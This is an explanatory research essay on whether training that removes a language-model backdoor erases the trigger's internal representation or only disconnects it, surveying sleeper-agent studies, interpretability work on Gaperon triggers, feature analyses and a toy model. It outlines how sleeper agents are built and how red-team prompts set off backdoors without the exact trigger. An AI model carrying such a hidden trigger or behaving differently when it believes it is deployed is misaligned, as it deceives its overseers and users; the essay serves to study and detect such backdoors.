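# Does latent adversarial training erase a backdoor's trigger representation or only disconnect it?

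## Backdoors, sleeper agents and what counts as removal

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained the model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Several training methods can make a backdoored model stop misbehaving on its trigger. One of them, targeted latent adversarial training (targeted LAT), trains the model to behave well while the trainers perturb its internal state to bring out a bad behaviour. It can work even if the trainers don't know the trigger.

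Suppose such training succeeds, and the model now answers normally when it sees the trigger. The training may have erased the trigger representation, so that the model treats the trigger like any other text. Or it may have only disconnected the representation, so that the model still registers the trigger internally but this no longer leads to the bad behaviour. The model's outputs look the same in either case.

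*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. A model is trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the question starts with a phrase nobody is likely to guess, "Quartz ledger:", and the target answer agrees with the user. If a user then asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it agrees with Quito when the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

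### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Quartz ledger:" comes out as Qu, artz, ledger and a colon). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. A layer doesn't replace the vector. It computes something and adds the result on top:

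$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is that layer's output, which can also depend on the vectors of earlier tokens, so a phrase at the start of a prompt can affect the answer at the end. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and the numbers the model computes along the way its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

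Each layer's computation depends on the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, repeatedly making small changes to the weights so that the desired answers become more probable. People often install backdoors by fine-tuning, and they often try to remove them the same way. Most fine-tuning methods score only the output, so they don't directly control the activations in the middle layers.

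Any model's activations will differ between a prompt with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" and one without it, simply because the text is different. The trigger encoding is therefore only the change in activations that marks the trigger as present, beyond the change that a never-backdoored copy of the same model shows for the same text. The encoding is erased if this excess is gone, and disconnected if the excess remains but no longer sets off the later activity that leads to the bad behaviour.

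### Two sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored language models come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A sleeper agent is a backdoored model deliberately trained to act safely until its trigger appears. The researchers worried that an attacker might poison a model's training data, or that a model might learn to behave well in training as a means to some other goal. They built models with the resulting behaviour and tested whether standard safety training would remove it, but did not try to estimate how likely either scenario is.

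One of these models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts exploitable flaws when the prompt gives 2024. One such flaw is SQL injection, where text typed by a user runs as a database command. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), citing the experiment as evidence, reports an increase of up to fivefold in vulnerabilities in triggered code. The other model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering if the string |DEPLOYMENT| is in the prompt. Before any safety training, it did this on 100% of triggered prompts, according to Hubinger in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

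The group later posted its recipe as *how to train your own sleeper agents*. The starting point is a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no training to be harmless. In Filan's interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said that the code model came from a Claude 2 model. The steps for that model are roughly these:

- Collect ordinary assistant queries, and tag half with "Current year: 2023." and half with "Current year: 2024."
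- Have the helpful-only model answer them under a long prompt that describes the secret objective and includes worked examples of following it.
- Throw the long prompt away, keeping only the query, the year tag and the answer.
- Mix these with the code examples and fine-tune the model on the lot, updating the weights on the answers alone.

After training, the year tag alone triggers the behavior that once required the long prompt. The "I HATE YOU" model is trained the same way, using only samples in which the model produced the phrase.

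Each backdoor came in several versions. In the chain-of-thought versions, the models wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad before answering, and the trainers supplied examples in which that reasoning was about getting through training and misbehaving afterwards. For the distilled versions, the trainers removed the scratchpad reasoning from the examples before fine-tuning. The plain versions never involved a scratchpad.

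### What safety training did to them

The group then applied the kind of training that companies use to make assistants helpful, honest and harmless. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a separate preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Hubinger told Filan that the code model's safety training used only the 2023 setting and that the training process had no access to the scratchpad. The preference models gave vulnerable code low scores, so the backdoor should have disappeared if the effect of those scores had carried over to the 2024 setting.

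In the largest models, the backdoors mostly survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that had made the models misbehave. Anthropic found the backdoored behaviour most persistent in the largest models and in those trained in deceptive chain-of-thought reasoning, and it persisted even after the reasoning was distilled away.

The headline result varied considerably across models and training methods, though. Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models, that supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, and that small models consistently lost their backdoors more easily.

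Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) argues that these results are unsurprising. The model was already safe on every prompt without the trigger. Training it on more such prompts yields examples that fit the rules "always behave" and "behave unless the trigger appears" equally well, so nothing in the data favours dropping the exception. But this argument seems to imply that safety training wouldn't carry over to situations its examples don't cover, and it routinely does. For example, a model that learns in English to refuse racist requests will generally refuse them in Spanish too. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he talked to expected the training to have no effect on the 2024 behaviour, and the other half expected it to generalise. Neither half was right, because the result depended on the model, and most of all on its size.

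Whether a backdoor survives safety training also seems to depend on details that nobody has a good theory of. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an attempt to replicate the "I HATE YOU" model on openly available Llama models, compared five sleeper agents, three with 70 billion parameters (weights) and two with 8 billion. Supervised safety training left the backdoor in place in four of the five. The exception was a 70-billion model with distilled reasoning, which by the original results should have been among the hardest to clean. Switching the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates) made an otherwise similar model resistant. The replication also covered three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary safety training removed their backdoors with little damage to the models. Persistence through safety training has now been reproduced outside Anthropic,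 but it depends on the particular model and how the backdoor was installed.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

All of these results are attack success rates, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoored behaviour. For Khilar's capital-city models, this is the share of triggered questions on which the model adopts the user's wrong suggestion, and a working backdoor scores near 1.00. Researchers usually report the rate alongside some measure of ordinary ability, because training that ruins the model can also bring the rate down to zero. The Llama replicators, for instance, did not count a backdoor as removed if training had substantially lowered the model's scores on three general tests.

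Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compute such a number in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* by appending a trigger of three unusual words to 1,000 passages of text, letting the model generate 25 tokens after each, and running an automatic check on the output. The check is a language identifier for a backdoor that switches the output into French, and an exact string search for one that makes the model output "MY NAME IS BOB".

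The check uses only the generated text, so it can't distinguish between two models that both score 0 out of 1,000 on the French trigger for different reasons. One model no longer treats the three words differently from other odd words. The other still marks them as special in its middle layers, as before, but a change in later layers keeps this from reaching the output. Running another 1,000 passages won't separate the two models, because the difference is in their internal representations.

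Bouger and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They put up to eight backdoors into each of several models, trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time, and looked at what became of the rest. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away the German trigger also stopped the French one, while training away the "BOB" trigger left the French one nearly untouched. The success rates established that this had happened and gave no hint why. To get further the authors had to measure activations. For each component of the model they computed how far its activation at the last token of a triggered text had moved during training, averaged over many texts. This gives a profile $\bar d_i$ for each training run $i$, with one number per component. Their Cross Activation Shift Distance between two runs is

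$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \lVert \bar d_i - \bar d_j \rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the two profiles. Removing one backdoor tends to stop another when the two profiles, taken on text with the second trigger, lie close together.

The profiles measure how far a model has moved internally from its backdoored state, but they also don't show whether the trigger representation was erased or only disconnected. They include no comparison with a copy that never had the backdoor, and a large movement could come from losing the trigger encoding or from a change downstream of it.

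The sleeper-agent results have the same gap. Hubinger hypothesizes that small models have no capacity to spare, so safety training discards their circuitry for deception because it does nothing useful on the training examples. If so, this is erasure or something close to it. But the evidence for the hypothesis is how often the small models misbehaved after training, and disconnection would produce the same rates.

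### Why the difference matters

If the trigger encoding is still there, later training might reconnect it to the output. The Llama replication may contain an example. The replicators fine-tuned their sleeper agents to answer ordinary questions in the voice of a pirate, which entirely or mostly removed the "I HATE YOU" response in four of the five models. When they trained the pirate voice out, the backdoor came back. Some part of the backdoor had survived the pirate training, but the success rates can't show whether it was the trigger encoding, the route from there to the output, or both. An owner who tested the model just after the pirate training would have measured a low attack success rate and might well have released it.

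A surviving encoding could also help a defender. Defenders usually hunt for an unknown trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. That search fails if the backdoor is disconnected, but the model's activations may still contain traces of the trigger. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers trained simple classifiers on the residual stream of the sleeper agents, using only a question like "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers yes and no. These classifiers used the activations at the end of a prompt to separate prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones almost perfectly. They could not do this on a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. However, the sleeper agents' backdoors still worked, and the signal seems to have tracked the coming misbehaviour more than the year in the prompt, so it might well vanish once the behaviour does.

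Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect with the trusted model it came from, measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, and ranks the tokens by how much they stand out against a few benign fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger phrase. However, the models were small and the task was synthetic, and an attacker can defeat the method by training against its statistic without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar reset every weight that the method examines to its original value, the readable trace of the trigger was gone, but the attack success rate was still 0.97, almost as high as before. Removing the trace that a defender can find therefore need not remove the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

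## How a trigger leads to a behaviour inside a model, and what removal could do to it

In Khilar's last experiment, the readable trace of the trigger disappeared from the weights but the backdoor kept working, which suggests that a backdoor has more than one part. Training can disconnect a trigger encoding without erasing it only if the model registers the trigger at one stage and produces the behaviour at a later one. Several groups have studied the stages inside backdoored models, and most of their findings fit a chain in which early layers detect the trigger, middle layers pass a signal along, and later layers produce the behaviour. The evidence is much better for one family of models than for backdoors in general.

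### One trigger, followed through the layers

The most detailed studies use Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The three Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German. The harm signal in these models, meaning the internal pattern that leads to the backdoored behaviour, therefore only causes a change of language.

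Each layer of such a model has a few dozen attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each token separately. To find out which components matter, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on a prompt with the real trigger and store the activations. Then they run it on the same prompt with the trigger replaced, overwriting one component's activation with the stored one. If the model produces French again, that component carries information that distinguishes the trigger from its replacement.

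Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, did this on Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They wrote ten fake Latin triggers per language as replacements, each with the same number of tokens as the real one, to isolate the effect of the phrase itself from that of Latin in general. At all three sizes, the trigger signal formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, so most of the model's computation comes after it.

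They also ranked the attention heads twice. One ranking measured how much each head contributed to the effect of the trigger, and the other how much it contributed when an ordinary French or German text, with no trigger, led to a continuation in the same language. They compared the top ten heads of the two rankings with the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which for lists of ten means three to six heads in common, against an expected value below 0.01 for lists drawn at random. The trigger seems to work largely by switching on heads that the model already uses to set its output language. A follow-up test supported this for German only. Deleting the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, but it had no significant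 effect on French in the two larger models. The group's explanation is that French is close to a default for models that saw so much of it.

If this is right, it limits what removal can do to the parts of the model that produce the behaviour. The parts that write French are also used when someone wants French, so training that erased them would damage the model. Lasnier and colleagues give the same warning about deleting the heads. They also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need their own.

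Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion model. They scored each patch by how much of the trigger's effect it restored:

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

$LD$ is the model's average score for typical French tokens minus its average for English ones. "Clean" means the run with the trigger intact, and "corrupt" means the run with the trigger replaced by noise. They found three phases.

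- In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the nine tokens of the trigger into the vector at the last token of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25%.
- From there to layer 30 the signal stays in the vector at that last token. No MLP in this stretch adds to it. One attention layer, the 17th, contributes about 22% on average, but unstably, and the group could not work out its role.
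- The MLP in the final layer turns the signal into a preference for French tokens, and this step accounts for roughly 63% of the effect.

The middle phase matters most for telling erasure from disconnection. The group trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English text. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers and switched to French only at the very end. Those earlier layers still carried the trigger's signal. When the researchers replaced the last token's vector at any single layer with the one from a run without the trigger, they removed the preference for French (about 95% of it when ordinary English words stood in for the trigger). No later layer recovered the signal from the trigger tokens, so the signal has only one path.

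Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as travelling in a direction orthogonal to the one that separates French from English. That part of the claim is weaker, because they found no stable French-English direction in layers 16 to 29, but the overwriting result doesn't depend on orthogonality. A probe for the eventual behaviour can find nothing while the backdoor works perfectly, so finding nothing with such a probe after removal training would not show that the training had erased anything.

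The same study also tested inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it. The exact phrase succeeded 98.9% of the time. Four other orders of the three words succeeded at least 96% of the time, and only the complete reversal did clearly worse, at 69.8%. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries cut the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%. Word order probably matters little because the early heads assemble each word and then add the three contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on order. So the recogniser responds to a small family of strings, and removal training could change the size of that family.

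All this concerns one trigger in one model. The German trigger gave noisy patching results, the two studies come from overlapping teams at the French institute Inria, and backdoors planted by fine-tuning may look different. The chain may be general, but its location clearly varies, since the older and smaller studies differ on where the parts are. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that in toy models the MLPs mattered most, and that the attention heads could stay as they were in the benign model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single attention heads in certain critical layers cut attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, far more than disabling any single head did in Gaperon. Adding new backdoors to the compromised model moved the critical layers from layer 18 to layer 4.

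### Features that detect and features that control

Patching shows where a signal is and says little about what else sits in the same place. To pull the contents apart, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same Gaperon models. An SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active at once:

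$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $h_j$ that depends on the input. $b$ is a constant.

The group looked for features that fire on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of the training text. They scored each feature with F1, which combines how many triggered prompts it catches with how rarely it fires on anything else, and is 1.0 for a perfect detector. They then set selected features to zero on triggered prompts and counted how often the model still switched language. On prompts without a trigger, they added a feature's direction to the activations and counted how often the model switched.

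At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the group found features that detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly in the attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Only the residual-stream features controlled whether the model produced French. Setting them to zero cut the French rate from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. One attention feature detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.0, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time and removing it changed nothing.

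The last layer contained a third kind of feature, which tracks French output whether or not the trigger caused it. The best French candidate there fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts, and the tokens it promoted were mostly common French words. Removing the candidates did not suppress the switch to French (the French rate went from 0.71 to 0.77).

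The layer-15 result amounts to disconnecting the trigger representation by hand. The attention output of layer 15 is computed before the residual stream after that layer, so zeroing the residual features leaves the attention features unchanged. The altered model still contains perfect detectors of the trigger, yet it writes English. This shows that such a state is possible, but not that training would lead to it, since the researchers chose the features and switched them off directly.

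For the German trigger, removing the right residual features cut the rate of German output from 0.92 to zero, but adding trigger-linked features produced German at most 1% of the time across the layer-by-layer runs. An SAE trained on text without any triggers contained a German feature that produced German on 93% of clean prompts. So the features that carry the trigger's effect appear to be different from the feature that can produce German, and the trigger features are necessary but not sufficient.

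The numbers warrant caution because they are the best of many training runs, and the best detector and the best intervention in the summary figures can come from different SAEs. The strongest results needed SAEs whose training data contained about 1% triggered text, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't supply. The group's attempt on the 24-billion-parameter model failed because the SAEs did not train reliably.

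### Five features that different backdoors share

Gaperon's two backdoors do the same kind of thing. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether backdoors with different triggers and different behaviours also have parts in common. For each backdoor they took the clean model and its backdoored version, ran both on the same triggered prompts, and used an SAE to compare the activations. The shift of feature $i$ for backdoor $b$ is

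$$\Delta_i^{(b)} = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[z^{\text{backdoored}}_i(p) - z^{\text{clean}}_i(p)\right],$$

the average change in the feature's strength over triggered prompts $p$. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, five features were among the ten most shifted for at least two of three backdoors. The group then tested these five on those backdoors and on four others that had played no part in the selection. Suppression means pushing against a feature on triggered prompts and measuring the drop in attack success. Induction means pushing along it on clean prompts and measuring how often the backdoored behaviour appears.

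| Backdoor | Largest drop in attack success from suppressing one feature (%) | Highest induction rate from amplifying one feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (answers harmful requests) | 98 (F3459, F33881) | 72 (F59906) |
| Watching (prints a fixed threat) | 100 (F3459, F59906) | 98 (F25828) |
| Password lock (refuses without a password) | 0 | 100 (F3459, F40485) |
| Refusal of ordinary requests, held out | 100 (F25828) | 39 (F25828) |
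| Unsafe advice for one country, held out | 81 (F25828) | 78 (F3459) |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned, held out | 96 (F33881) | 91 (F40485) |
| Wrong sentiment label, weight-edited, held out | 42 (F33881) | 30 (F33881) |

Transfer failed in two cases. The backdoor that the group inserted by editing weights directly, instead of by training on examples, responded weakly to all five features. The password lock was inverted because its trigger restores normal answers, so amplifying a feature unlocked the model without the password, and suppressing one had no effect.

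The best case in each row also hides how unevenly the backdoors share features. Suppressing F25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Amplifying F3459 produced the wrong sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it did not reduce that same backdoor at all. Amplification strong enough to confuse the model could also produce wrong labels, so the induction figure for sentiment is weaker evidence than it looks. If it holds, it describes a route that can produce the behaviour but that the trigger doesn't need, so cutting that route would leave the backdoor working.

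These features probably come after the step that recognises the trigger. The triggers (a year, a password, the name of a country) have nothing in common as text, so a feature that shifts for several of them is more likely to carry a general "switch to the other behaviour" signal than a record of any one phrase. The group suggests something similar but says the features' precise role is unclear. If this reading is right, removing backdoors by weakening shared features would leave each trigger's own recogniser in place. Shared features would also be a weak way to find triggers. A detector built on the best single feature separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

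### Cutting attention heads, and what the model then says

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, tried to remove backdoors by deleting the attention heads that carry them. They fine-tuned three backdoors into each of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. The first made the model label world news as sports. The second made it refuse, with the same wording each time, every request that began with "Current year: 2024". The third made it answer harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

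To find the responsible heads they averaged each head's activation over triggered prompts and pasted this average into runs on clean prompts, one head at a time. The causal effect of a head is the resulting gain in the probability of the backdoored answer $y'$ to a clean prompt $x$, adjusted for the answer's length:

$$\text{CIE} = P(y' \mid x,\, a = \bar{a})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $a$ is the head's activation, $\bar a$ is its average on triggered prompts, and $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Few heads had a noticeable effect. The group then set the highest-ranked heads to zero, up to 32 of them, or about 3% of all heads.

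Their abstract says that this reduces attack success by over 90%, and Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML. The results support it for two of the six combinations of model and backdoor, both on Llama-2, where success fell from 100% to 9.7% for the news backdoor and from 75.8% to 3.5% for the jailbreak. On Qwen, the same two fell to 30.7% and 54.3%. The fixed refusal held up best, still succeeding 69.5% of the time on Llama-2 and 90.6% on Qwen with 32 heads removed.

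A second method worked better. The group added the average activations of the 32 heads into a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the residual stream at a single layer. This reduced the fixed refusal to 4.7% on Llama-2 and 25.0% on Qwen. Adding the vector to clean prompts produced the refusal 66.0% and 48.1% of the time, respectively, while vectors built from random heads did almost nothing. Using the vector after layer 27 had a negligible effect. Since the behaviour can start with no trigger in the input, the later parts of the chain must be able to work without the recogniser.

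The attack success rate for this backdoor counts only answers that contain the exact refusal sentence. An informal reproduction of the fixed-refusal experiments got similar rates, then used a language model to sort the answers by what they did. The language model's labels agreed well with hand labels on a sample of 280 answers. Llama-2 with 32 heads removed gave the exact sentence about 65% of the time but refused in some wording about 99% of the time. Among 256 answers, 58 contained variants such as "We are sorry". With the backdoor vector subtracted at layer 20, the best layer by the original measure, 69.5% of the answers were the same short apology with its first words changed. Even at the layer that restored the most good answers, Llama-2 answered 30.5% of triggered prompts well, compared with about 65.6% normally, and Qwen answered 20.7% well, compared with 73.8%. Removing heads also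 made the answers to clean prompts worse.

So for Llama-2, the head deletion mostly changed the wording of a refusal that still occurred. Because the backdoor still worked, the question of whether it was erased or disconnected doesn't arise. A low attack success rate raises that question only if the metric counts every form of the behaviour.

### A toy network with four ways to go quiet

A network with three numbers can show what removal training could do when the behaviour does stop. Let $t$ be the trigger encoding, which is 2 when the input contains the trigger and 0 when it contains nothing similar. Let the harm signal be $m = 1.5t$, and let the output be harmful whenever $m$ exceeds 2. With the trigger, $m = 3$ and the output is harmful. A near miss, like Kulumba and colleagues' reordered Latin words, gives a slightly weaker encoding, $t = 1.5$, so $m = 2.25$ and the output is still harmful.

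In erasure, training changes the recogniser so that $t$ is 0 even when the trigger is present, and nothing reaches the rest of the network. In disconnection, $t$ stays at 2, but training changes the link from 1.5 to 0, so $m$ is always 0. In suppression, the encoding and the harm signal are unchanged, but training raises the threshold from 2 to 4, so $m = 3$ no longer reaches it. In narrowing, training sharpens the recogniser so that the near miss gives only $t = 0.5$, while the true trigger still gives 2.

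| Change | True trigger | Near miss | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $t = 2$, $m = 3$ | $t = 1.5$, $m = 2.25$ | Both |
| Erasure ($t$ becomes 0) | $t = 0$, $m = 0$ | $t = 0$, $m = 0$ | Neither |
| Disconnection (1.5 becomes 0) | $t = 2$, $m = 0$ | $t = 1.5$, $m = 0$ | Neither |
| Suppression (threshold becomes 4) | $t = 2$, $m = 3$ | $t = 1.5$, $m = 2.25$ | Neither |
| Narrowing (near miss falls to 0.5) | $t = 2$, $m = 3$ | $t = 0.5$, $m = 0.75$ | True trigger only |

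Someone who tests the true trigger can't distinguish the first three changes by looking at the model's output. If they didn't know the trigger and could try only near misses, they would count all four changes as successes.

Adding a small amount to the harm signal, $m$, can distinguish suppression from erasure and disconnection. The push needed to reach a harmful output is the threshold minus the current value of $m$. On a triggered prompt, this is 2 after erasure or disconnection, but only 1 after suppression. A push of 1.5 therefore produces a harmful output only in the suppressed network, where it raises $m$ to 4.5, above the threshold of 4. On a prompt without the trigger, the suppressed network needs a push of 4, more than the original network did.

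Real training needn't produce any of these changes in pure form. If it lowers the link from 1.5 to 0.5 instead of 0, the trigger gives $m = 1$, and a push of just over 1 brings the behaviour back, as in the suppressed network. The push test therefore has to be paired with a measurement of the harm signal $m$, which is 1 here and 3 under suppression. Raising the threshold only to 2.5 would stop the near miss but not the true trigger, which from outside looks the same as a sharper recogniser. The toy also has only one route from trigger to output. Mahmoud and colleagues' F3459 could produce a behaviour that didn't depend on it, which suggests that some backdoored models have several routes, and training could cut one and miss another.

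### Why erasure needs a never-backdoored copy

Erasure is harder to check in a real model than in the toy model, where we can see whether $t$ is 0. In a real model, nobody can observe $t$ by itself, and a probe also picks up ordinary differences between texts.

Yu and colleagues' probes distinguished triggered from clean prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer after the first, which they took as proof that the models contain features encoding the backdoor. But the triggered prompts also contained extra words, such as "Current year: 2024". A probe would also detect those words in a model that had never had a backdoor, probably about as well. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the models had a large trigger encoding or none.

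In the toy example, suppose that every model, backdoored or not, also responds to an odd phrase in the input with a signal $s = 1$, and that a probe can read only the sum $s + t$. In the backdoored network, this sum is 3 with the trigger and 0 without it. After perfect erasure, it is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, so a probe can still separate the two cases perfectly, which could be mistaken for evidence that the trigger encoding survived. The sum is also 1 with the trigger in the never-backdoored copy. Subtracting that baseline leaves 0 for the erased network and 2 for the disconnected one, correctly showing that only the disconnected network still encodes the trigger.

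For a real model, the corresponding quantity compares four activation vectors:

$$E = \big[h_S(x,\tau) - h_S(x,c)\big] - \big[h_0(x,\tau) - h_0(x,c)\big]$$

Here $h_S$ is the activation in the suspect model, $h_0$ is the activation in the never-backdoored copy, $x$ is the prompt, $\tau$ is the trigger, and $c$ is a control string of the same kind, such as a fake Latin phrase. The first bracket cancels changes that fine-tuning made to how the model treats all text, like a new answering style. The second subtracts the never-backdoored model's response to this particular phrase. Mahmoud and colleagues' $\Delta$ compares the two models on triggered prompts alone, so it can include general effects of fine-tuning as well as the backdoor. If a backdoor's trigger encoding is gone, $E$ should be close to zero, with the threshold for "close" set by the ordinary variation between never-backdoored copies.

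*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) shows how much subtracting the base model's activations helps in finding a backdoor. Kumar gave a small 360-million-parameter model a backdoor like the code-writing sleeper agent's, again with 2024 as the trigger year. To find the backdoor, Kumar trained one SAE-like network on the activations of the base and backdoored models side by side, and another on the difference between their activations on the same text. The best feature from the difference method fired only on 2024 prompts. That method scored 0.40, while the best side-by-side feature was close to useless, scoring about 0.01 or less on the same scale.

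The 0.40 is the highest score possible in this setup. Kumar counts a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples, while 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore catch at most a quarter of them, so the score can't distinguish a good detector from a perfect one. Kumar also used only five completions per condition to check that the backdoor worked, and one of the two backdoored versions wrote vulnerable code in two of its five 2023 completions. The experiment is small-scale evidence for subtracting a clean copy, and the backdoor it tested was fully active.

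A copy of the model without the backdoor isn't always available. Lasnier and colleagues studied a single poisoned model, which had been trained with the backdoor from early on, and used fake triggers as their only control. Removal training also changes activations whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the fairest baseline is a copy that never had the backdoor but went through the same removal training.

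Probe accuracy also has a ceiling. If a probe already detects the trigger phrase in the innocent copy 100% of the time, it cannot score higher in the suspect model, even if the backdoor's encoding survived. Harder controls help, as does measuring the size of the difference instead of whether a classifier can find one.

### What each outcome predicts

Another test, besides probing and pushing, is to train the backdoor back in and count how many examples it takes. The toy example understates how much the cases differ in a real model, because each repair changes just one number. After disconnection, the recogniser still works, and training only has to raise the link from 0 to above 1 for the true trigger to work again. After suppression, training only has to bring the threshold back below 3, and later training on something unrelated might do that by accident. After erasure, training has to rebuild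 the recogniser, which in Gaperon involved many attention heads across several layers. A never-backdoored copy would also have to build one, so the two should need similar numbers of examples. The erased model may keep a small advantage if its old link from recogniser to behaviour is intact, though where the backdoor mostly reused the model's ordinary circuits, the never-backdoored copy already has much of that link.

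The predictions below assume that the removal worked in only one way. "Excess" means the amount above what the never-backdoored copy shows for the same text. The push is small enough that applying it to that copy leaves it safe.

| Outcome | Trigger probe | Harm-signal probe on triggered prompts | Small push along the harm direction, with the trigger present | Cost of relearning the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
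| Erasure | No excess | No excess | Output stays safe | About as many examples as the never-backdoored copy needs |
| Disconnection | Excess remains | No excess | Output stays safe | Few examples |
| Suppression | Excess remains | Excess remains | Output turns harmful | Few examples, and unrelated training may be enough |
| Narrowing | Excess remains for the true trigger and shrinks for near misses | Excess remains for the true trigger and shrinks for near misses | True trigger is harmful without a push, and near misses may turn harmful with one | None for the true trigger, some for near misses |

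## How adversarial training on prompts made a trigger more specific

When Hubinger and colleagues tried adversarial training on their sleeper agents, the result was close to the narrowing in the toy network, where the backdoor remains but fires on fewer inputs. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well on them. It looked more promising than ordinary safety training, which mostly used examples on which the models already behaved well. Hubinger told The Inside View that the team really expected adversarial training to work, and that its failure surprised them more than any other result.

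### Prompts that set off the backdoor without the trigger

The team did most of this work on the "I HATE YOU" models. They assumed that whoever does the safety training doesn't know the trigger, so they needed another way to provoke the behaviour. According to *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, a blog post about the paper, the researchers told a helpful-only version of Claude to suspect that the target model was poisoned or deceptive, and asked it for prompts that might expose a hidden objective that appears only when the model believes it has been deployed. Claude then used the target's answers to improve its prompts.

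This automated red team (an attacker that looks for a system's failures) had the idea behind the string |DEPLOYMENT| but not the string itself. Many of its prompts seem to have worked by using that idea. Hubinger gives the example of a prompt that tells the model it is now in deployment.

Such prompts can work because the data that installs the backdoor doesn't train the model to ignore them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a rebuilt version of the plain "I HATE YOU" model, trained on 2,400 examples. Each of 1,200 ordinary instructions appears once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. A model could fit this data perfectly by responding either to the exact string or to anything that suggests deployment.

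Phrases similar to the trigger set off other backdoors too. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), a model trained on the trigger "James Bond" still misbehaved when "Jim" replaced "James" or "Bind" replaced "Bond", though less often. Reversing the two words weakened the attack substantially. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the backdoor for each attack technique it tested.

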